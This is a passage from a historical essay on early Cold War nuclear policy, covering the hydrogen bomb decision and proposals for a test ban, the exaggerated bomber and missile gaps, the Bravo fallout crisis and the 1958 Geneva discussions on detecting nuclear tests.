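Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options his advisers gave him, building the bomb or renouncing it unilaterally. But he argues that they should have offered a third, developed from the Fermi–Rabi pledge. The United States could have proposed to the Soviet Union that neither country test a thermonuclear device, while both remained free to continue theoretical work.

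Such a ban would have needed much less inspection than the control plans of 1946, which had to cover mines, factories and reactors. The General Advisory Committee had found that only a full test could show whether a hydrogen bomb design worked, and a full test was hard to hide. American aircraft could collect debris outside Soviet territory, as they had in September 1949, and the commission believed it would detect the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. If the Soviet Union did test, the United States could resume its own programme while its fission bombs protected it. Even after a successful test, a country would need time to turn the device into usable weapons. In 1952 American officials expected this to take the United States about eighteen months.

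The weak point of the proposed ban was the definition of a thermonuclear test. Boosted bombs also use fusion, and the General Advisory Committee wanted to test one in 1951. A ban on all tests involving fusion would have stopped work on boosted bombs, while a ban on large two-stage bombs would have allowed the Soviet device of 1953. Negotiators might have settled on a yield limit, but a pure fission bomb could reach half a megaton, so the limit would have had to be fairly high or cover fission bombs too.

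Bundy gives several reasons why nobody developed Fermi and Rabi's proposal. Advisers worked in such secrecy that George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many bombs his country had. Fermi and Rabi did not lobby for their proposal, and nobody asked them to elaborate. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that a control plan less strict than the 1946 one would provoke too much opposition to be ready in time. On 21 October Oppenheimer had still called some exploration of the hydrogen bomb unavoidable, and Bundy suspects that dislike of the bomb's promoters helped push him into opposing all development.

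Bundy slightly overstates the case when he writes that nobody presented Truman with alternatives. In its memorandum, the commission told the president that two advisers favoured renouncing the bomb only if the Soviets gave the same pledge, and it listed the likely detection of a Soviet test among its premises. Strauss and his fellow commissioner Gordon Dean suggested a secret approach to Moscow about controls before any decision to go ahead. Truman therefore had the main elements of an alternative in November 1949, but he had no worked-out proposal, and no adviser argued for one in January.

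Vannevar Bush, a member of a disarmament panel that advised the State Department, revived the idea in 1952, when the two-stage design was ready and the first full test was planned for 1 November. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists the other consultants present as Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA, Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment and John Dickey of Dartmouth College. Bundy worked with them and enclosed the minutes of their June meeting in his *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952), so he knew the group's work from the inside when he wrote about it in 1982.

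The panel wanted to postpone the test and offer the Soviet Union a standstill, under which neither side would test a thermonuclear device. Bush thought the first true test would destroy the last chance of keeping such weapons out of both arsenals. Until then, each government could give up a weapon it did not have. A successful test would show the United States that its design worked and give the Soviet Union a strong reason to catch up.

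Bush took his argument to Acheson, who thought the programme had too much technical and political momentum to stop. Bundy agrees that by then it almost certainly did. In a memorandum printed just before Lay's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), some State Department officials also argued that the United States held an unusually favourable position against the Soviet Union in the disarmament talks and should not risk it by changing course without careful study. The panel was also held back by fear of leaks. According to an office record in the Truman Library (1952), its members were asking Acheson in early September whether they should write a report at all.

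Some people suggested that Truman delay the test until after the presidential election, but he thought that would let politics interfere with national security. No one asked him to delay it for the sake of a standstill. The test took place a few days before the vote, and *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) notes that Teller had pressed for it.

### The tests and the real American lead

The test series shows why people have disagreed about how close the race was.

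| Date | Test | Yield | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 megatons | Two-stage; used liquid fusion fuel and weighed about 80 tons |
| November 1952 | King (US) | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | RDS-6s (Soviet) | 400 kilotons | Single-stage bomb with layers of uranium and fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Two-stage; used solid fuel and was easy to adapt for aircraft |
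| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 (Soviet) | About 1.6 megatons | Two-stage; dropped from an aircraft |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) corrects the usual account of the American lead by counting from Mike to the Soviet two-stage test of 1955, which makes the lead three years. Strauss and others counted only the nine months from Mike to the Soviet test of August 1953, and they concluded that Truman had acted barely in time. An aircraft could carry the device tested that August, which Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* notes as an advantage over Mike. But its layered design limited the amount of fusion fuel, and its yield was slightly lower than that of King, which used no fusion.

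The designers of that last Soviet bomb cut its yield by about half, replacing some of the fuel with inert material to protect the population, according to *The Race Accelerates* by German Goncharov, a physicist from the Soviet weapons laboratory. The first attempt to test it, on 20 November, failed because clouds covered the target. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) how the crew had to abort with the bomb on board.

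In Washington, the new Soviet test again helped those who wanted to continue. The day after the explosion, Strauss, who by then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to President Eisenhower about the next American test series. He proposed announcing it within about a week of the Soviet news, when people who wanted to end all testing would be less likely to object (Atomic Energy Commission, 1955). Their campaign had grown after Bravo's fallout injured people far from the test site.

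### How far behind the United States could have fallen

Truman had asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, which bore on whether they would match American restraint. But restraint might have been safe even if they did not match it. The United States might still have had time to catch up, and its fission bombs might still have deterred an attack. York, a weapons physicist who had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, a competitor of Los Alamos, tried to work out what would have happened if the Soviet Union had gone ahead alone.

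In both of York's alternative histories, the United States follows the General Advisory Committee's advice in 1950, but the Soviet Union does not show the same restraint. The Americans continue to develop boosted bombs and large fission bombs and to do theoretical research. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tests its layered device. American scientists detect the fusion reactions at once, and the United States starts a crash programme.

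The actual American programme took about 32 months from the spring of 1950 to reach the Mike test. At the same pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have reached that point in April 1956. York thinks the work might have gone faster, because the scientists would have had better computers, more theory and the results of the booster tests. He therefore puts the first American superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

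| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American crash programme begins | 1950 | After August 1953 | After August 1953 |
| First American two-stage test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet two-stage test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | 3 years | About 1 to 3 years | From 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |

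In the worst case, a pause of nearly three and a half years would erase the three-year American lead and leave the United States about five months behind. More probably, the Soviet programme would also slow down, because its scientists would not have the Mike test as proof that a much better design existed.

York does not think a few months would have mattered. It usually took years to get from a first test to large-scale deployment, and the United States had more production capacity. In 1955 it had about twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which was only beginning to build a long-range bomber force.

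Later Soviet evidence supports York on the importance of American tests, though Bravo seems to have mattered more than Mike. Soviet scientists had begun looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before Mike. After Mike, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the bomb project, ordered them to put every effort into the layered device they were already building. According to Goncharov, the scientists discovered how to use radiation to compress the fusion fuel only in March and April 1954, after reports of Bravo convinced them that the Americans had an effective method. Without either test, they would probably have needed longer, which makes York's worst case less likely.

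The same evidence gives reason to doubt York's estimate for the United States. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description of a bomb igniter based on radiation compression in March 1948, yet Soviet physicists took six more years to arrive at the two-stage design. Teller and Ulam found it while scientists were preparing a 1951 fusion test that the United States had added in response to the first Soviet bomb. Under a policy of restraint, that test might not have happened. York assumes that American scientists starting in 1953 would have had the crucial idea about as quickly as they actually did, but they might have taken longer. A delay of another year or two would have put the United States well behind in this type of bomb, although it would still have had far more warheads and bombers.

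Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks it fails politically. In his view, a president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb and then had to announce an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered enormous political damage. The fear is reasonable, since the first Soviet fission test caused alarm even though scientists had predicted its timing almost exactly. But Bundy's objection concerns the president's political survival, and it leaves York's conclusion about military safety largely intact.

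### Whether Moscow would have stopped

The Soviet evidence gives much less reason to hope that the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Goncharov traces theoretical work by Yakov Zel'dovich's group to June 1946. Stalin received a translation of Fuchs's hydrogen bomb papers in April 1948, and on 10 June his government ordered research into whether such a bomb could be built. Andrei Sakharov joined the project that month and had thought of the layered design by the autumn. All this happened before the first Soviet fission test and more than a year before Truman's decision.

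Truman's announcement may have sped up the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. Within four days of it, the committee that supervised the Soviet project discussed the hydrogen bomb. On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered a layered bomb with a yield of one megaton, to be ready in 1954. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) says the programme became a high priority because of the successful fission test of 1949, which had freed the laboratory's best people for new work. Both events probably contributed, but neither started the programme.

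Sakharov thought American restraint would have made no difference. In his memoirs he wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on either way. They also had other reasons to be suspicious. Holloway recounts that in September 1948 Truman had endorsed a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons promptly in a war. A promise to forgo one weapon while American factories produced more of the others would have been a weak signal of peaceful intentions.

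The early Soviet programme was also partly a reaction to an American threat that did not yet exist. Soviet leaders read Fuchs's papers as evidence that the United States might be making major advances, and demanded drastic measures. The American project had low priority at the time, and the main design in the papers never worked. Less American research might therefore have slowed Soviet research in the 1940s, but by the time Truman had to decide, the Soviet Union had its own designs and teams.

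Sakharov's judgement concerns a unilateral halt, and a mutual test ban might have had somewhat better prospects. It would not have required Soviet mines and factories to admit foreign inspectors, a requirement that had been one of Stalin's main objections to the Baruch Plan. But it would have preserved the large American advantage in fission bombs and denied the Soviet Union a weapon that might offset it. Bundy complains that the Americans never asked, when asking would have required no pause longer than the negotiations. He does not claim that Stalin would have agreed quickly, or that a ban would have lasted.

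York also thought delay might have improved the chance of limiting arms. If neither side had developed the two-stage bomb before the mid-1950s, the decision whether to build it would have fallen to Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were both more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the chance of success at much less than even, but thought the benefit would have justified a small risk. By the time Khrushchev could negotiate, the United States had already tested Mike and Bravo, and the Soviet Union was close to a two-stage bomb.

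## The supposed bomber gap and missile gap, 1955–1961

Between 1955 and 1961 the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range bombers, and it had more ICBMs ready to fire almost from the time that either side had any. Many American officials, politicians and journalists nevertheless believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in bombers and then in ICBMs. These mistakes made restraint harder to argue for, because a country that thinks it is losing has little reason to consider a pause. The American missile programme also kept growing after the government learned that there was no gap.

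Most of the forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret papers in which the American intelligence agencies tried to reach a common view and recorded dissents in footnotes.

### From an air show to 500 bombers

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet jet bomber that looked able to reach the United States. The bombers flew over in one formation of ten and two of nine, and air force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says that the same ten aircraft apparently flew past more than once, and that these were probably all the Bisons there were. Nobody has confirmed this, according to Fred Kaplan's chapter on the missile gap, which Bird and Bird reprint in the CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

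The display seemed to support a calculation that the air force was already making. Attachés could watch the Moscow factory that built all the Bisons. Analysts took its floor space from German wartime photographs, assumed two shifts of workers, and applied a "learning curve", the rate at which American aircraft factories sped up production with experience. They then added a second factory that they expected the Soviets to build, and arrived at about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. The figure looked right because American targeting studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about that many to destroy the targets analysts believed it wanted to hit, but the production estimate already assumed that the Soviets were building as fast as they could.

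The 1956 estimate therefore put the Soviet force at 500 bombers within four or five years. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 turboprop Bears, its other heavy bomber, in service. In March 1956 the analysts had cautioned that their evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, and that they were relying partly on their own judgment of what Soviet leaders would consider necessary.

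CIA economists found the error in the Bison production estimate by studying the aircraft's tail numbers. The US Air Force had assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. But the economists saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each plane was built, and the gap between numbers 22 and 24 was about as long as the gap between 24 and 31. The factory could hardly have built six planes in the second gap when it had built only one in the first. If it built Bisons in batches of five, Soviet output was about half the estimate, and the assumptions about shifts, factories and Soviet aims were probably wrong too.

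Photographs also cast doubt on the bomber gap. In July 1956 the U-2, a secret American spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet, photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bison bombers at any of them. According to the C&E Museum, a Canadian military museum, this allowed the White House to refuse the air force extra B-52 bombers. But the government could not reveal its source, and the public argument continued.

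### Sputnik and the Gaither report

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent, and Americans could no longer assume they led in technology. Eisenhower said publicly that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air", and his popularity fell sharply (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

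According to Kaplan, Sputnik also ended the argument about bombers without making anyone rethink Soviet intentions. Analysts dropped the large bomber forecasts because the Soviets now seemed to have chosen missiles, but they applied the same number to missiles. On 12 November 1957 they forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 in 1961. Later analysis put the Soviet force at 4 launchers in mid-1961 and 38 in mid-1962.

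Eisenhower had received the Gaither report five days before that forecast. Rowan Gaither's panel, which drew on more than ninety people, had begun by studying how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. In its report, which the Joint Committee on Defense Production published as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), the panel warned that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles instead of 80, and faster work on Polaris, the submarine-launched missile. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and fallout shelters and better defences for the population would add $25 billion. The entire defence budget was then $38 billion a year. The panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and took its figures from the intelligence agencies.

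The Gaither panel warned that American bombers could be destroyed on the ground. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers, kept most of them on the ground at a limited number of bases. Robert Sprague, who had taken over as the panel's director, told Eisenhower privately that on a recent day without an alert, few of them could have taken off within the likely warning time. The panel recommended dispersing the bombers and getting crews into the air faster, which would make sense even if the Soviets had only a few missiles.

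*Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records Eisenhower's reply. He wanted the country to be neither panicked nor complacent, and he asked how much of its income Americans would agree to spend on defence and whether the panel's programme would require economic controls. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, argued that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military power was at its height. He thought the United States could "write off" its European allies if it built shelters they could not afford.

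The administration built neither the shelters nor the 600 missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the panel explains that in January 1958 the National Security Council mostly asked for further reports. But the missile programme grew. *Presentation to the NSC by Holaday* reports that the Pentagon was by then planning 130 first-generation ICBMs. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that the government began or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957.

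### Khrushchev's boasts and the missile forecasts

On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. His claims were largely bluff, but they were hard to disprove. That June, CIA analysts reviewed them and accepted that mass production had begun.

The table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers the agencies expected. A missile was of little use without a launcher, and launchers were easier to find from the air than missiles. The figures come from the published estimates, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and Parkinson and Potter's CIA history, which is in the same collection as Kaplan's chapter.

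| Date of estimate | Army and navy, for mid-1961 | CIA or majority, for mid-1961 | Air force, for mid-1961 | CIA or majority, for mid-1963 | Air force, for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 140 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | "A few" | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
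| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It needed huge support facilities, and its very cold liquid fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders deployed only a handful and waited for a smaller missile, the SS-7. American analysts saw the SS-6 tests continue and reasonably expected a large deployment.

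### Why the errors ran upward

Nearly all the forecasting errors in these years were overestimates. Soviet secrecy explains why the estimates were uncertain, but uncertainty alone should have produced underestimates too.

One reason was that earlier estimates had described what the Soviets could do instead of what they would probably do, as Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates told the National Security Council in January 1960. Vice President Nixon made the point more sharply in the same discussion, saying analysts had assumed that the Soviets would do everything they could and make no mistakes, while the Americans would do less than they could and make several. The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 430th Meeting of the National Security Council*, published by the Office of the Historian, records both remarks.

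Analysts also worked backwards from what a Soviet attack would require. In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, they calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to cripple SAC's bases, but the results varied too much with the assumptions to serve as a forecast. They still relied heavily on reasoning about Soviet strategy because they had not positively identified a single operational launch site. In June 1961, CIA analysts wrote that for bombers, by contrast, they could start from good information on production and on the units in service (CIA, 1961).

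The lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile force was itself a reason to doubt the forecasts. By August 1958 the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs, and American engineers thought a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. Thomas Lanphier of Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM, concluded that the CIA had missed most of the tests. The CIA investigated, found no missed tests, and slowly concluded that its forecast was wrong. In 1959 an outside panel that had expected a total of 30 to 40 tests by July learned that there had been 25, and decided that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace. One CIA analyst estimated that the forecast deployment would require up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find signs of them.

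The air force replied that the Soviets were hiding their missiles. SAC's intelligence officers, who were more alarmed than the rest of the air force, showed visitors pictures of barns and medieval monasteries that they believed concealed ICBMs. A large Soviet force would mean more targets to hit and more American missiles lost in a Soviet first strike, which were both arguments for a bigger air force programme. The army and navy had the opposite interest, since they competed with the air force for money. Their estimates came closest to the truth in 1960 and 1961, but other agencies had some reason to distrust them, because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

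These disagreements were secret, and Congress mostly heard the air force's version. Lanphier took his suspicions to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the air force who hoped to run for president in 1960. Symington complained to Eisenhower that the CIA was misleading him. Eisenhower had already asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap. He told Symington that the senator's sources could not know everything, but he did not mention the U-2.

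When the CIA lowered its forecasts in early 1960, senators suspected that the administration had changed its method to protect itself. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap that year, and the National Park Service notes that his opponent, Richard Nixon, would not reveal secret intelligence to refute him.

Many strategists outside the government were no better informed. At RAND, a research institute that worked for the air force, Albert Wohlstetter argued that what mattered was how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack, not simple counts of missiles. This was a better measure than Symington's, but Wohlstetter and his colleagues tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought they were being cautious. The air force had not told them that some agencies expected only 50.

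### How photographs closed the gap

To disprove a missile gap, the CIA had to show that the Soviet Union did not have hundreds of launchers anywhere in its very large territory. U-2 flights covered the Soviet test ranges but missed many of the areas where missiles might be. Eisenhower also suspended the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected sites, including Plesetsk in the north, and the overflights ended.

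Corona, a satellite that photographed the ground and returned its film to earth, succeeded that August on the fourteenth attempt. According to Bird and Bird, its first film had more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had taken. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but the satellite could cover whole regions, and the Soviet Union could not shoot it down. Satellites later let both superpowers check compliance with arms treaties.

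In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that Khrushchev had almost no ICBMs. US intelligence agencies cut their forecast in June but could not decide whether they were finding few launchers because there were few or because the Soviets hid them well. Over the summer, Corona satellite photographs showed no missiles at many suspected sites and revealed others still under construction.

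On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, with only the air force dissenting. They now put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and did not expect it to grow much for some months. The upper figure was still far above the true number because they had good coverage of only a little over half of the areas most likely to contain launchers. Their forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 was accurate.

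The Soviet Union did have many other missiles. The same estimate put its medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Western Europe.

### Why the American programme kept growing

Eisenhower resisted much of the pressure for more weapons but accepted some. At the January 1960 meeting where Gates said the new estimate showed virtually no missile gap, the president approved an increase from 20 ICBM squadrons to 27 and from 9 Polaris submarines to 12, although he doubted that even 140 to 200 Soviet missiles would be decisive. He also worried aloud about firing missiles on a false warning.

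Kennedy went much further. In March 1961 he asked Congress to speed up Polaris and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM that could be kept ready in an underground silo. He did not reverse these plans after the new estimate that September. The programme eventually produced a force of 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines carrying 656 Polaris missiles.

In *Politics and Force Levels* (University of California Press), Desmond Ball argues that Kennedy and his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, arrived at these totals largely because of politics and bargaining within the government. Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defence, and the air force wanted far more Minutemen than McNamara did. The military writer John D. Gresham reports that SAC's commander pressed for about 10,000. A thousand Minutemen could therefore look like restraint in Washington, although that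 was eleven times the number of ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had in mid-1963.

McNamara also made a strategic argument in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive. He recommended forces that could answer a Soviet attack by striking bomber bases, missile sites and other nuclear installations, to limit further damage to the United States. By that reasoning, the United States should have needed fewer missiles once it learned that the Soviets had few missile sites. But McNamara was planning for the middle of the decade, and in their September 1961 estimate the intelligence agencies had declined to forecast Soviet numbers beyond mid-1963. The planning was also well advanced by then. General LeMay's recommendations for the forces of 1963–1967, listed in the Office of the Historian's *September 1961*, are dated three days before the estimate.

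The supposed missile gap had thus helped to start a programme that no longer depended on it. The Joint Committee on Defense Production observed in 1976 that Kennedy won funds for many of the strategic weapons that the Gaither panel had wanted to expand. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy asked McGeorge Bundy for a history of how the missile gap had come about.

### A costly mistake or a reasonable hedge

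In a 2022 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay on claims of new arms races, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl treat the missile gap as a "mistaken sprint". They draw on the political scientist Charles Glaser's idea of suboptimal arming, in which a state arms in a way that does not fit the dangers it faces. They argue that the United States did not need to rush its ICBMs to deter the Soviet Union, and that rushing them hastened the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning. They recommend gathering more intelligence and listening to dissenters, such as the army and navy, which the government largely ignored.

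The main figures come from Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, who recalled that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets four ICBMs against about forty American ones. But the estimate gave 10 to 25 launchers, and four was the later count. The United States was ahead on either figure. It is less clear how much the American rush to build missiles hastened their arrival, because the Soviet Union had been working towards an ICBM since soon after the Second World War. American restraint would more plausibly have affected how many missiles the two sides built than whether they built them.

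Belfield and Ruhl accept that scientists were right to pursue the atomic bomb in 1942, given what they knew about Germany, and that a sprint can rest on a mistake without being dangerous. The same defence applies to some American decisions of the late 1950s. Missiles took years to build, the evidence was poor, and a surprise attack on SAC could have been catastrophic, so it was reasonable to pay for protection against a threat that might not exist.

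That argument works best for measures that made American forces harder to destroy, such as dispersing bombers and sending missiles to sea. These would have reduced the danger whatever the Soviets built. The argument is weaker as a defence of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, since by late 1961 the government knew that the immediate threat was small and that satellites would probably reveal a large build-up before it was complete. In the September estimate, analysts expected to detect the construction that a much faster Soviet programme would require.

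Supporters of the larger force can point out that, after years of overestimates, American forecasts in the 1960s were too low. Penkovsky had warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, analysts tended to underestimate Soviet forces because they did not see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments. The Naval History and Heritage Command also credits American missile superiority with the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis.

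The later Soviet build-up does not clearly support the hedge, however, because Soviet leaders were partly responding to the number of American weapons. In March 1963 the intelligence agencies saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, but they judged in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* that it was far from willing to accept inferiority. Soviet leaders would probably have wanted a larger force in any case, but the size of the American force gave them a higher number to aim for.

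## The fallout scare and the test moratorium, 1954–1961

From early November 1958 until 1 September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons, the one real pause of the period. The three governments had no treaty or inspectors and relied on each other's word. They stopped largely because the public was alarmed about fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions, which endangered people even in countries at peace.

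### Bravo

The fallout scare began on 1 March 1954 with Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation is that the designers assumed one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb was inert, when in fact it also produced fusion fuel. The full details of the error are still classified.

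The bomb stood on an islet in a coral reef, and its explosion dug a crater a mile wide. The pulverised coral picked up radioactive material and fell as ash. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces a military analysis from that May, which found that such a bomb could contaminate about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. The 50-megaton Soviet test of 1961 was more than three times as powerful but left much less fallout, because its fireball did not touch the ground.

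The United States evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but it did not evacuate the people of Rongelap, 110 miles from the test, until two days after the explosion. The islanders suffered vomiting and burning skin, and later skin lesions and hair loss. American doctors treated them and used them to study the effects of fallout, in a secret programme called Project 4.1 (National Security Archive). In April the islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests, or at least to require better precautions. American officials replied that there was no medical reason to expect permanent harm.

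The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. The boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the navy had drawn to keep out spies, not to protect health. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, when the limit for Atomic Energy Commission staff was 3.9. One of the men, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that radiation may have made worse. The American government had tried to keep the test secret but could not once the boat reached port.

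### How fallout became a public issue

In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against any moratorium because they thought the United States was ahead in weapons technology and the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up, either by cheating or by pulling out at a convenient time. Eisenhower was tempted. He told the National Security Council in May that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a moratorium would put pressure on the Russians. But he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, and nothing came of the proposal.

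Scientists gave the campaign much of its authority. On 9 July 1955 Bertrand Russell published the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Nine other scientists also signed it. The manifesto mentioned the Japanese fishermen, but it was mainly an appeal to give up war, since a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control from 1957. The chemist Linus Pauling campaigned more directly against testing, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

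The health argument centred on strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission. It resembles calcium chemically, so it passes from contaminated grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. A tooth takes up most of its strontium while forming, so it preserves a record of exposure in the first months of life. The physician Louise Reiss, who directed the survey, published its first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed rising levels of strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. Later work found about fifty times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950.

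The survey's first results appeared two months after the moratorium had collapsed, so it could have influenced only the later treaty, although it is sometimes credited with stopping the tests. It measured exposure, not illness. How many people fallout harmed is still uncertain, because each person's dose was small and scientists disagree about the effects of small doses. The Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied any harm, while its own studies raised questions about strontium in food. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American government study from 2001, which estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

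In 1958 the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill up to 10,000 people worldwide over the next 5,000 years, according to *Chapter 3. «The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, part of an online biography at sakharov.space. His figure assumes that even the smallest dose of radiation can do harm. Khrushchev personally approved one of Sakharov's articles for publication abroad, where it was useful propaganda.

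### Why both governments agreed to stop

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did the same. The offer was awkward for the United States, which was about to begin its own series. Secretary of State Dulles asked his advisers whether further refinement of nuclear weapons was worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

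Eisenhower also had new technical advice. After Sputnik he had brought more scientists into the White House, and one of them, the physicist Hans Bethe, led a study of a possible test ban. Bethe's group expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of 1958. It concluded that a ban would preserve that lead, because the Soviet Union could not improve its weapons much without tests that the United States would probably detect. The Joint Chiefs had cited the same lead as a reason not to stop testing. They and Bethe's group disagreed mainly about whether the Soviet Union could test secretly despite a ban.

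State Department analysts thought Soviet leaders wanted a test ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb and to resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons.

### What the Geneva experts proposed

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts, from 1 July to 21 August 1958, to work out how to detect secret tests. They agreed on four main methods for tests on or near the earth's surface: detecting the pressure wave in air or water, detecting the radio pulse from the explosion, detecting the shock wave in the ground, and collecting radioactive debris with aircraft and ground stations.

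According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the experts recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land and about 10 ships. Each post would need about 30 specialists. The posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and up to 1,700 on land with fewer earthquakes.

The need to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes determined the size of the monitoring network. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards, so the first movement at every distant station should be a push. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. Using this difference required a clear first movement at five or more well-placed stations, and small shocks were often too faint to produce one.

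The first Western design needed about 650 stations to identify explosions as small as one kiloton, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. The two sides then raised the threshold to five kilotons. The Soviet scientists thought 130 stations would be enough for this, but they eventually accepted the Western figure. They also agreed that a country's own planes could collect samples over its territory with foreign observers on board. Scoville, writing for the CIA, took these concessions as evidence that Moscow wanted an agreement.

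The network was supposed to identify at least 90 percent of five-kiloton shocks. That would still leave perhaps 100 suspicious events a year, and inspectors would have to visit some of them. Finding proof would be hard. The inspectors would look for new mine shafts or unusual traffic, and might have to drill hundreds of feet to get a radioactive sample. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection.

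### Earthquakes and big holes

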